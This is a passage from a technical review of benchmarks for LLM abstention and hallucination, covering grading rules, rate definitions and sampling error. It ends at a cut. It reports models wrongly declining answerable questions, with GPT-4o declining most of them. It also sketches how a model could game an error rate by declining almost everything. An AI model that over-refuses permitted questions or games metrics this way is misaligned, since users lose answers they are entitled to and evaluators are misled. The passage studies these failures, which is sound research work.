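This check was weaker than four approvals suggest. On the single-document set, GPT-4o and Nova Pro approved more than 99% of the versions from every writer, so almost all the rejections came from Claude and DeepSeek. The reviewers also agreed poorly on which versions were sound. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement, ranged from 0.06 to 0.44 between pairs of reviewers.

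A specialist in computational linguistics then examined 180 accepted versions from each set and passed 93.1% of the single-document ones and 88.3% of the multi-document ones. These rates suggest that around 7% and 12% of the questions don't work as intended. The real shares could be higher, because the specialist saw the original question, the intended defect and the recipe, and knowing which defect to look for may make it more convincing. A stricter check would be to give reviewers only the altered question and text and see whether they decline to answer.

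### Withholding an answer and naming the reason

The test instructions described each kind of defect and told models to reply with the matching code if they could not answer. This probably made the defects easier to notice than they would be in ordinary use. In the table, the right reason counts only when the model declined a question it should have declined, and all the figures are percentages:

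| Model | Single document: rightly declined | With the right reason | Wrongly declined | Several documents: rightly declined | With the right reason | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.1 | 73.0 | 32.2 | 53.0 | 36.1 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9 | 62.3 | 36.7 | 70.3 | 47.4 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7 | 51.8 | 62.8 | 94.0 | 39.9 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0 | 46.3 | 25.5 | 52.9 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
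| o4-mini | 78.5 | 52.0 | 17.8 | 52.1 | 26.2 | 32.9 |

"Rightly declined" and "with the right reason" are shares of the questions that models should decline, and "wrongly declined" is a share of those they should answer. GPT-4o had the highest rate of right abstentions in the multi-document set, at 94%, but it also declined 89% of the questions it should have answered, so it hardly distinguished between the two kinds. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 distinguished them better, but answered nearly half of the questions they should have declined.

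Every question that the models should have answered had a low-strength alteration, so the wrong abstentions don't measure how often the models decline ordinary questions. Whether a slight discrepancy justifies declining is also partly a matter of judgment.

On the single-document set, the leading models recognized some defects much better than others. On average, they declined and gave the right reason for 88% of questions with missing information and 83% of those with contradictions. With ambiguous questions, they did so only 31% of the time and gave an answer half the time. They gave the expected reason for just 8% of questions with the wrong level of detail, and for 82% they cited missing information instead. This is hardly a serious mistake, since a text that gives two of 50 salaries is indeed missing the other 48. *EnterpriseRAG* accepts any reply that indicates the model can't answer,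 which avoids disputes about the right reason but can't show whether the model understood the defect.

When the needed information was missing from a set of ten passages, the leading models still answered 57% of the questions, compared with 12% on the single-document set. The other passages may have contained plausible substitutes for the missing fact, but the two sets also use different source questions, so the number of passages may not be the only cause.

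Longer reasoning did not help. Claude 4 Sonnet named the right reason in 73.0% of cases without extended reasoning and in 71.9% with up to 4,096 tokens of it. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that further training is more promising. They compare the open model OLMo 2 before and after training on preferred and rejected replies, but this evidence is weak. The average gain in declining for the right reason was only 2.8 percentage points, and almost all of it came from one of the four model sizes.

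### What removal and alteration can reproduce

Foo and colleagues prefer removing the needed information from the documents, because this resembles a common failure in which a search returns text on the right subject without the needed fact. They criticize an earlier benchmark for changing the evidence to contradict well-known facts, since a working system is more likely to retrieve related but insufficient text. This objection applies less to RefusalBench, where the contradictions are usually within the supplied material, because documents in a real collection can easily disagree, for example by giving different revenue figures.

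Altering documents covers more kinds of defects and shows which ones a model misses. But it can make abstention seem necessary when a fuller answer would be better. If one report gives revenue as $10 million and a later correction gives $12 million, a model should explain the difference and perhaps prefer the correction, but RefusalBench's reply codes don't allow such an answer.

| Retrieval problem | Removing evidence | Altering evidence |
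|---|---|---|
| The needed fact is absent but related facts remain | Yes | Yes |
| Supplied passages contradict each other | No, unless the source already does | Yes |
| The text has the wrong level of detail | Only by chance | Yes |
| The only document is out of date but internally consistent | No | No |
| The answer depends on a picture or table | No | No |
| A better search would have found the answer | No | No |

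An outdated document is especially difficult because it may answer the question clearly. If a search returns only last year's visa rules, nothing in the text is missing or contradictory, but a model that follows it will be wrong. For practical reasons, the library that built PolicyBench discards facts that depend on pictures or tables. For driving rules, this excludes questions about what a road sign looks like. RefusalBench contains only English text.

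Removing a document also doesn't remove what the model already knows or can guess. *DeclineCraft* (2026) treats questions as unanswerable when their reference answers come from pages dated after a cutoff. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% accuracy on these questions, although its published knowledge cutoff is earlier than all of those pages. Models denied the premise in 32.4% of their replies to these questions without search, compared with 13.8% after a single search. Such a denial may be false, since the later page could describe what the model claims does not exist.

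PolicyBench and RefusalBench supply a fixed text, so a model can't reword the query, open another page or look for a newer version. A system that can do these things may not need to abstain when its first search fails. Testing this requires a live or simulated search, as in CRAG, and a record of what each search returned and what text the model received. Researchers could then tell whether a wrong answer came from the search or from the model.

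## Instructions to the model and grading of its replies

A model's scores also depend on what researchers tell it about declining to answer and on how they classify its replies. Either choice can change the rates of wrong answers and abstentions, even with the same model and questions.

### Permission and warnings

The plainest prompt asks for an answer and leaves out abstention. Kim, Choi and colleagues ran several models with such a prompt, then with the one that permitted the reply "UNANSWERABLE". These are their results on HotpotQA, with a mix of helpful and unhelpful texts:

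| Model | Correct, no permission | Wrong, no permission | Correct, with permission | Wrong, with permission | Abstained, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4% | 56.6% | 35.9% | 51.7% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.3% | 54.7% | 35.9% | 48.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.9% | 54.1% | 34.6% | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.1% | 55.5% | 37.6% | 20.7% | 41.7% |

Without permission to abstain, these models almost never did. With it, Qwen's correct answers fell by 6.5 points and its wrong answers by about 35. The two Llama models lost more correct answers than wrong ones, so permission made their results worse unless wrong answers are weighted more heavily than correct ones. The prompt that gave permission also contained a worked example of an abstention, so the permission alone may not explain the change.

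In the prompt for AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues instructed the model to give only the answer. If it did not know the answer, or needed more context or tools, it was to make this clear, because that was better than giving a wrong answer. Their paper describes this as an instruction to answer only when confident, but the prompt doesn't mention confidence. A model that is 60% sure of a date could reasonably either answer or abstain. Unlike some other prompts, this one also doesn't state how many points a wrong answer loses, so the model has to set its own threshold for answering.

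### An option to decline

A multiple-choice test can include abstention as one of the choices, so that nobody has to interpret the reply. Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2024) built such a test, Abstain-QA, in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* It has 2,900 questions with five choices each, one of which is always "I Don't Know/None of the Above". In half of the questions, the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, so that abstaining became the correct choice. A set of 900 questions covers the ragas, or scales, of Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that is probably rare in training data.

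The researchers asked the models each question with only the answer choices, with a warning about the consequences of a wrong answer, and with a harsher warning meant to put emotional pressure on the model. The table gives results for the Carnatic questions with no warning and with the milder warning. The abstention rates on answerable questions follow from the published totals, because half of the questions are answerable.

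| Model | No warning: correct on answerable | No warning: abstained on answerable | No warning: abstained on unanswerable | Warning: correct on answerable | Warning: abstained on answerable | Warning: abstained on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0% | 7.8% | 32.8% | 42.6% | 17.2% | 50.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 32.8% | 12.1% | 27.3% | 24.0% | 40.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 24.6% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
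| Mistral 7B | 25.7% | 1.3% | 3.5% | 20.0% | 26.5% | 35.5% |

Picking at random among the four real choices gets 25% of the answerable questions right. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B did little better, so their answers showed almost no knowledge of the subject, but without a warning they hardly ever used the option to decline.

The warning increased abstention on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and somewhat more on the unanswerable ones. Mistral 7B mostly became more likely to abstain on any question, as its abstentions rose by 25 points on answerable questions and by 32 on unanswerable ones. The harsher warning had no consistent effect. On unanswerable questions, GPT-4 Turbo's abstentions rose further, to 62.2%, but Mixtral 8x22B's fell back to 54.2%. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to the same wording.

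The option does not separate "None of the above", a claim about the choices that a model can make only if it knows something about the subject, from "I don't know", a statement about the model itself. The difference matters for a test of abstention, but an expert who sees that the right raga is missing and a beginner who has never heard of any of them would choose the same option and get the same credit. Two separate options would distinguish them.

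In another version, Madhusudhan and colleagues had the model rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and they counted every answer rated 3 or less as an abstention. With the milder warning, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's abstentions from 10.2% to 39.1% on unanswerable Carnatic questions and from 2.0% to 46.5% on answerable ones, so its confidence ratings did not help distinguish the two kinds of question.

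Artificial Analysis includes an option to decline in two multiple-choice tests in its Decision Index of 2026. One is an adaptation of AA-Omniscience, and the other uses questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The index is mainly for decision models, which assign a probability to every choice instead of writing a reply. Such a model can therefore decline by degrees. If *p* is the probability it gives its chosen answer, and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the question scores

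50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²).

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.8. It scores 98 if the answer is right and 18 if it is wrong. If it moves 0.3 of that probability to "I don't know", the scores become 87.5 and 37.5. The model loses 10.5 points if the answer is right and gains 19.5 if it is wrong, so the move raises its expected score only if the answer is likely enough to be wrong.

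### A prompt that lists reasons to abstain

*AbstentionBench* tested a much longer instruction, written as a system prompt, which is text that precedes the user's question and sets general rules for the model. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" when there was too little evidence for a definite answer, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, lacked detail or made incorrect assumptions. Even when a question came with answer choices, the model was to pick one only if the question was well specified.

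The prompt made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often when they should, without a significant loss of precision. The researchers consider it useful in practice but doubt that it improves models' ability to reason about uncertainty.

That doubt is reasonable because the faults named in the prompt are largely the faults in the benchmark's questions, so the prompt gave the model a checklist for the test. It also gave every model the date of its last knowledge update, December 2023, and permission to mention this to the user. The grader counts such a disclaimer as an abstention on questions about changed facts, so part of any gain on those questions could come from the model repeating the date. Scores without the prompt are closer to ordinary use, since chatbot users seldom supply such a list, while scores with it are more relevant to a company that can write its own system prompt.

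### From word lists to model graders

A program can sort replies by searching them for certain words. Kim, Choi and colleagues used a list of 19 expressions, including "unanswerable", "unknown", "not sure", "irrelevant" and "debate", and treated a reply that contained any of them as an abstention. The method takes little computation, and anyone can repeat it exactly.

Matching replies against the word list also produces obvious mistakes. If the question is what Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas held across Illinois in 1858, the correct reply "a series of debates" contains a listed word and would be counted as an abstention. The list also includes "do not know" but not "don't know", so it misses the most common abstention in English. This omission probably had little effect when the prompt asked for the fixed reply "UNANSWERABLE", but it could matter more with the plain prompt, where a model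 had to decline in its own words.

Other researchers have compared replies with typical abstentions using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This catches rewordings of "I don't know", but AbstentionBench reports that it is too narrow for the variety of replies the benchmark is meant to count. For example, the benchmark counts "Leopards don't have wings" as an abstention when the question is "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", though the reply's meaning has little in common with "I don't know".

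Many benchmarks now use a language model as the grader. In AA-Omniscience, the grader receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Near misses are graded partially correct, so they don't count as wrong answers.

Some examples in the grader's instructions conflict, which makes the line between the grades less clear. If the reference answer is "100 million", "100.2 million" is correct. If the reference is 28, in millions of dollars, "28.1 million" is only partially correct because it is more detailed than the reference. A number should match the reference to its last significant figure, but a height of "1.75" counts as correct when the reference is 1.73 m. A software version of "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is 1.5.0, although the explanation calls it "correct but incomplete", which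 seems to describe the partial grade. Similar replies may get different grades depending on which example the grader follows.

### Agreement with people

Jackson and colleagues chose a September 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. They had compared it with GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a large Qwen 3 model, and its grades were closest to human grades. They did not publish how often its grades agreed with human grades, so the size of the remaining error is unknown. A model's overall score hardly changed over ten runs of the benchmark, so random variation is unlikely to be a problem, but the grader could still repeat the same mistake in every run.

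The AbstentionBench researchers published more. They labelled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B by hand, used half of them to adjust the grader and tested it on the other half:

| Grader | Agreement with people | Share of its "abstained" labels that were right | Share of real abstentions it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

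They used the smallest grader because it was cheaper and about as accurate overall. The test had about 150 replies, so a difference of one percentage point is one or two replies. The graders made different kinds of errors, though. The larger ones rarely mistook an answer for an abstention but missed about a quarter of the real abstentions.

Even with 88% agreement, grading errors shrink the measured differences between models. The published figures imply that the small grader recognised 83% of abstentions and mistook about 9% of other replies for abstentions. Suppose one model abstains on 70% of unanswerable questions and another on 40%. The grader would classify about 61% and 39% of their replies as abstentions, so a true difference of 30 points would appear as 22.

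The errors may also be larger elsewhere in the benchmark. The hand-labelled replies came from two ordinary chatbots on general questions, while some of the benchmark's most discussed results concern reasoning models on mathematics and science. The grader's prompt also includes the label that indicates whether the model should have abstained. The researchers told the grader that this label could be wrong and served only for reference, but it may still bias the grader towards the desired behaviour when a reply is ambiguous, which would make models look better than they are.

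When the researchers gave the grader a reasoning model's written reasoning as well as its final answer, the grader found more abstentions, but more of them were on questions that had answers. The effect was strongest for models such as s1.1, which was trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Such a model expresses doubt as a normal part of its reasoning, and that doubt doesn't warn a user who sees only a confident final answer.

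### Replies that are hard to classify

Many disagreements between graders come from replies that contain both an answer and some doubt, or neither. The question in the first two rows below is who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. The table shows how each reply would fare under the published rules:

| Reply | Word list of Kim, Choi and colleagues | AA-Omniscience | AbstentionBench |
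|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know, but it could have been Alvin Goldman" | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained |
| "Carl Ginet, but I'm not sure" | Correct or abstained, depending on which check comes first | Probably correct | Abstained, if the doubt is strong enough |
| "Leopards don't have wings" | Wrong | No rule | Abstained |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained |
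| Nothing at all | Wrong | Abstained | Incorrect on answerable mathematics and science questions |

AA-Omniscience counts a reply that says "I don't know" and then guesses as an abstention, even if one of the guessed names is right. The grader's instructions include an example of this, in which the reply suggests "Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". Such a reply gets no penalty if the guess is wrong and no credit if it is right, so a model could not raise its accuracy by adding "I don't know" to every reply. SimpleQA's rules grade the guess instead, so a model that often replies this way would have more wrong answers on SimpleQA and more abstentions on AA-Omniscience.

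When a reply gives an answer and then expresses doubt, small changes of wording can decide the grade. "Carl Ginet, but I'm not sure" contains an expression from the word list, while "Carl Ginet, but I'm not certain" does not. A model grader is less sensitive to wording, but it must still judge how much doubt turns an answer into an abstention. AA-Omniscience largely avoids the problem by instructing models to answer without an explanation, though this also suppresses hedged answers, which many users would find helpful.

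Replies that correct a false premise are hard to grade only when a benchmark's developers did not expect them. AA-Omniscience is meant to contain no false premises, so its grader has no rule for a reply that disputes the question. If a question does contain a mistake, the grader may count a correction as a wrong answer. The model graders also count safety refusals as abstentions, as SimpleQA's rules do.

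Empty and unfinished replies are the least like a decision to abstain, because a reasoning model may reach its length limit before it answers, or a connection may fail. AA-Omniscience's rules list an empty response as an example of "not attempted", so a model that often runs out of space can look cautious. For answerable mathematics and science questions, the AbstentionBench researchers told their correctness grader to mark an empty reply as incorrect, which makes the same model look unreliable. This can affect many replies. One small reasoning model failed to reach a conclusion on more than half of a set of unanswerable mathematics problems. Counting unfinished replies separately would avoid both distortions.

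### Errors in the reference answers

How much false reference answers distort a model's results depends on how often the model is right, because they can only cause true answers to be marked wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 3% of its reference answers are false, about the rate that OpenAI's researchers estimated for SimpleQA. Two hypothetical models attempt every question, and neither gives any of the false reference answers.

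| | Model wrong 5% of the time | Model wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Really wrong answers | 50 | 400 |
| True answers marked wrong | 28.5 | 18 |
| Recorded wrong answers | 78.5 | 418 |
| Increase caused by false references | 57% | 4.5% |
| Share of recorded errors that are not the model's | 36% | 4% |

The false references matter little for the weaker model, but they account for more than a third of the stronger model's recorded errors. They also make its progress harder to see. If its developers halved its real error rate to 2.5%, the recorded rate would fall only from 7.9% to 5.4%, and a model that never made a mistake would still have a recorded rate of 3%.

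When a third annotator checked SimpleQA, the automatic grader marked 56 of the annotator's answers as wrong, but only 13 were the annotator's own mistakes. The recorded error rate was therefore more than four times the real one.

Some models now have recorded hallucination rates low enough for false reference answers to matter. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience v1.1. Assuming, only for the arithmetic, that the model answered half of the questions correctly, 4% of its remaining replies would be recorded as wrong, or 20 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. False references at SimpleQA's rate could produce about 15 of those 20. Without an estimate of label error for AA-Omniscience, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the model's recorded errors are real.

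Checking this by hand gets easier as models improve, because they give fewer wrong answers to check. In the invented example, a person would have to look up 78 or 79 answers for the stronger model and 418 for the weaker one.

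## Ways of counting wrong answers and abstentions

After grading, researchers have counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and sometimes of partly correct answers. They can divide the number of wrong answers by several totals, and the choice of total can change which of two models looks better.

### Three rates for wrong answers

In these formulas, *c* is the number of fully correct answers, *p* the number of partly correct ones, *i* the number of wrong ones and *a* the number of abstentions. If a benchmark has no partly correct grade, *p* is zero.

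| Rate | Formula | What a user can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect-answer rate | *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) | How likely a question is to get a wrong answer |
| Error rate when attempting | *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*) | How likely an answer is to be wrong, once the model has given one |
| AA hallucination rate | *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) | How often the model answers wrongly when it fails to answer fully correctly |

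The incorrect-answer rate lets someone who plans to ask a model thousands of similar questions estimate how many wrong answers to expect. To judge whether to trust an answer the model has already given, a user needs the error rate when attempting. Some researchers report its complement, the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly, which *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) calls "conditional accuracy". The AA hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't answer correctly. This rate is harder to apply to a single reply, because a user can't tell in advance which questions the model will fail to answer correctly.

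Two models in *KGHaluBench* (2026) show how much the total matters. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the benchmark's subjects correctly, but Llama abstained far more often. The first row below is published, and the other two follow from it by arithmetic:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 30% | 59% |
| Attempted answers | 44% | 60% |
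| Replies that were not correct | 49% | 96% |

The gap between the models is 17 percentage points in the second row and 47 in the third, although the replies are the same.

Researchers have used the name "hallucination rate" for several of these measures. In KGHaluBench it is a share of all replies. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for healthcare, it is a share of the replies that were not correct, much like the AA rate. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) it means answering when the model should have abstained. Readers therefore need the denominator to interpret a published "hallucination rate" of 30%.

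### What happens when a model learns more

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstains on the other 25. The table shows how three different changes would affect its rates:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Incorrect-answer rate | Error rate when attempting | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
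| Learns 15 facts on which it used to abstain | 65 | 25 | 10 | 25% | 28% | 71% |
| Learns 15 facts that it used to get wrong | 65 | 10 | 25 | 10% | 13% | 29% |
| Withholds a fifth of its answers at random | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 33% | 33% |

In the second row, the model gives 15 more correct answers and the same number of wrong ones, but its AA hallucination rate rises from 50% to 71%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model fails to answer correctly. The model now correctly answers 15 questions on which it had abstained, so that group shrinks from 50 to 35 but still includes all 25 wrong answers.

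The model has not become more likely to guess. On those 35 questions, the original model also gave 25 wrong answers and abstained on 10, so its rate there was already 71%. To check whether further training has made a model guess more, developers could compare the two versions only on questions that neither answers correctly.

The last row shows the opposite problem. A model that withholds answers at random is no better at recognising its mistakes, but its incorrect-answer rate and its AA hallucination rate both fall. Its error rate when attempting stays at 33%, since it withholds correct and wrong answers in the same proportion. However, a model could bring that rate down to zero by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest. Accuracy falls in both cases, so reporting it alongside these rates would reveal the problem.

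Lucky guesses also lower the AA hallucination rate. Suppose a model taking a test with four choices per question guesses at random on half of the questions it doesn't know and abstains on the rest. On average, a quarter of the guesses will be correct and drop out of the calculation, so the rate will be 43% instead of 50%. The effect is small when a question asks for an exact date or an obscure name.

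### Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5

The same differences appear in published results. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 16% and an AA hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Haiku therefore failed to give a fully correct answer to 84 of every 100 questions. It gave wrong answers to 26% of those 84, or about 22, compared with about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

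| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | GPT-5 (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (published) | 16% | 39% |
| AA hallucination rate (published) | 26% | 81% |
| Incorrect-answer rate (arithmetic) | 22% | 49% |
| Wrong share of the answers graded correct or wrong (arithmetic) | 58% | 56% |
| Abstentions and partly correct answers (arithmetic) | 62% | 12% |

The fourth row leaves out partly correct answers because the published figures don't separate them from abstentions, so it is slightly higher than the true error rate on attempted questions. Rounding in the published percentages could also account for nearly all of the two-point difference between the models.

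Haiku gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, but the answers it did give were no more likely to be correct. Jackson and colleagues class Haiku as a model with lower knowledge and higher reliability, which is true only if reliability means abstaining instead of answering wrongly.

Haiku's abstentions are more useful in a system that can look things up, and Jackson and colleagues suggest using models like it in such systems. Leaving aside partly correct answers, if every abstention triggered a search, Haiku would search for about 62 of every 100 questions and answer 22 wrongly without searching. GPT-5 would search for 12 and answer 49 wrongly. Which model is better depends on what a search costs and how often it finds the answer.

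### Abstaining on the right questions

The three rates above don't depend on whether a question has an answer. Benchmarks that include unanswerable questions can also measure whether a model abstains on the right ones. Wen and colleagues sort the replies into five counts:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | *N*₁ | *N*₂ | *N*₃ |
| Unanswerable question | Not possible | *N*₄ | *N*₅ |

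The following measures use these counts, with recall as *AbstentionBench* defines it:

| Measure | Formula | What a user can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unanswerable questions answered | *N*₄ / (*N*₄ + *N*₅) | How often the model answers a question that has no correct answer |
| Recall of abstention | *N*₅ / (*N*₄ + *N*₅) | How often the model declines such a question |
| Precision of abstention | *N*₅ / (*N*₃ + *N*₅) | How often an "I don't know" means that the question has no answer |
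| F1 of abstention | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Whether precision and recall are both high |
| Over-abstention rate | *N*₃ / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₃) | How often the model declines a question that has an answer |

Recall and the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers always add up to 100%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is close to the lower of the two when they are far apart. It is useful for ranking models but doesn't correspond to any risk that a user faces.

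These names also vary between papers. Itai and colleagues use "abstention rate" for what AbstentionBench calls recall, while Madhusudhan and colleagues use it for abstentions as a share of all questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues also use "precision" for the share of answers that are correct, which does not measure whether abstentions were justified.

Recall has a second definition that can give quite different results. Wen and colleagues divide *N*₅ by *N*₂ + *N*₄ + *N*₅, which treats a wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed chance to abstain. That is reasonable, but their formula for precision treats an abstention on the same question as a mistake, so a model that doesn't know the answer lowers its recall if it guesses wrong and its precision if it abstains. Under this definition, a model can also raise its recall by learning more facts, without changing how it treats unanswerable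 questions.

Like AbstentionBench's labels, the over-abstention rate treats all answerable questions the same, whether or not the model can answer them, because researchers usually can't tell from an abstention whether the model's answer would have been correct. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) distinguishes abstentions on facts the model knows from those on facts it doesn't, but acknowledges that the two are hard to tell apart in a single model's results. Telling them apart is easier when researchers compare several training methods on the same underlying model.

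*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a way to observe the answers hidden by abstention. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer every question and to add an "I don't know" mark when it lacked the knowledge. They could then calculate precision as the share of marked answers that were wrong, and over-abstention as the share of correct answers that were marked. On SciQ, a set of science questions, 78% of the marked answers were wrong, and the model marked only 4% of its correct answers.

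### How the mix of questions changes precision and F1

The fall in precision from 96% to 19% in the earlier example, when unanswerable questions became rarer, follows from a general formula. If *s* is the share of unanswerable questions, *r* is recall and *o* is the over-abstention rate, then

precision = *s* × *r* / (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *o*).

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, measured *r* and *o* on matching questions. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each in one version with the correct option and another with a wrong option in its place. Both versions let the model choose "I abstain from answering". Claude Fable 5.1 abstained on 46.9% of the questions without a correct option and on 36.1% of those with one. The table applies these two rates to different mixes of questions:

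| Questions without a correct option | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of a program that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 47% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 57% | 47% | 51% | 67% |
| 90% | 92% | 47% | 62% | 95% |

The model's F1 triples between the first row and the last, although its behaviour doesn't change. F1 is hard to interpret without a baseline, as the last column shows. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, as in the original test, always abstaining gives an F1 of 67%. It also scores 67% on the version of F1 used by Wilcox and colleagues, which uses the second definition of recall. All eight models they tested scored lower than that, and the best, OpenAI's Astra, scored 62%.

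The mix of questions with and without a correct option also changes the error rate among attempted answers. Across both versions of the questions, about 62% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were wrong. On the versions with a correct option, about 30% were wrong, according to a calculation from the published results. Every answer to the other versions was wrong because they had no correct option.

Recall and the over-abstention rate don't depend on the mix in this way, so anyone who has both can calculate the precision to expect on their own questions. The difference between them also shows how much the model responds to a missing answer. For Claude Fable 5.1, it was 10.8 percentage points. But language models wrote and checked all the Arctic questions, and no expert reviewed them. If some options marked wrong were defensible, or some marked correct were faulty, the true difference could be larger.

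A similar effect makes precision hard to compare between subjects. The knowledge-score study also tested R-Tuning, an older training method. On medical questions, 83% of the answers that the R-Tuning model marked "I don't know" were wrong, but so were 80% of all its answers, so random marks would have been almost as precise. On SciQ, the precision was only 48%, but the marks gave a user more information because just 35% of all the model's answers were wrong.

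### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its developers could have asked, and another selection would give slightly different rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error of a rate *q* measured on *n* independent questions is the square root of *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of *q*, and intervals calculated this way would contain the rate for the whole pool in about 95 of 100 draws.

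| Measured rate | 300 questions | 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±3.4 points | ±1.1 points |
| 25% | ±4.9 points | ±1.5 points |
| 50% | ±5.7 points | ±1.8 points |

Ten times as many questions make the confidence interval about three times narrower. The interval applies to the pool of questions that the same developers would have written and selected in the same way. If they kept only hard questions, it doesn't account for how results would differ on everyday ones. It also doesn't account for errors in the reference answers.

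Rates calculated from only some of the replies have wider confidence intervals. The AA hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it uses fewer replies for more accurate models. If a model answers half of 300 questions correctly, its rate is calculated from the other 150, and a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ±8 points. With 3,000 questions, the margin is about ±2.5 points.

Chance affects a benchmark score through the selection of questions and through variation in the model's replies to the same question. Running the benchmark again changes the replies but keeps the questions, so it doesn't reduce the error from question selection. If the 300 questions happen to include unusually many on a subject the model knows little about, those questions will lower its accuracy in every run.

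Miller separates the two effects in a formula. Let *V* be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, *W* the average variance of its scores on repeated attempts at one question, and *K* the number of runs. The variance of the average score is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*.

More runs shrink only *W*/*K*, while more questions shrink the whole expression. In Miller's example, the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *V* 1/12 and *W* 1/6. The errors are then:

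| Test | Replies | 95% error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, one run | 300 | ±5.7 points |
| 300 questions, ten runs | 3,000 | ±3.6 points |
| 300 questions, unlimited runs | Unlimited | ±3.3 points |
| 3,000 questions, one run | 3,000 | ±1.8 points |

Running the same 300 questions ten times takes as many replies as running 3,000 questions once, but leaves twice the error. Researchers who treated the replies from the ten runs as answers to 3,000 separate questions would wrongly report an error of ±1.8 points. Scores on AA-Omniscience were stable over ten runs, which supports the decision by Jackson and colleagues to run each model only once. However, an accuracy of 39% on 6,000 questions still has a sampling error of about ±1.2 points.

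Repeated runs are still worthwhile when replies vary a lot. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

The standard error is larger than the simple formula suggests when questions are related. If several questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may get all of them wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points when he accounted for questions sharing a passage. SQuAD 2.0 also has several questions per paragraph, and SimpleQA's 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities may be related in the same way.

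Comparisons between models can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Suppose two models each have an incorrect-answer rate of about 25% on the same 300 questions. Treating their results as unrelated gives a margin of error of ±6.9 points for the difference between their rates. If their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question reduces the margin to ±4.9 points.

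Wilcox and colleagues used the same principle to compare the two versions of each Arctic question. They repeatedly drew random sets from their 194 questions, always keeping both versions and all three runs of a question together. For Claude Fable 5.1, the 95% interval for the increase in abstention when the correct option was missing ran from 5.7 to 16.1 points. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained 2.5 points more often, but its interval ran from −1.7 to 6.9, so the test can't show whether that model responded to the missing option.

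## Combining right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in one score

A leaderboard ranks models by one number, but a model can raise its rate of correct answers by guessing more, or lower its rate of wrong answers by abstaining more. Benchmark developers therefore combine the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score, and must decide how many correct answers make up for a wrong one. That decision also determines how sure a model should be before it answers.

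### Break-even confidence

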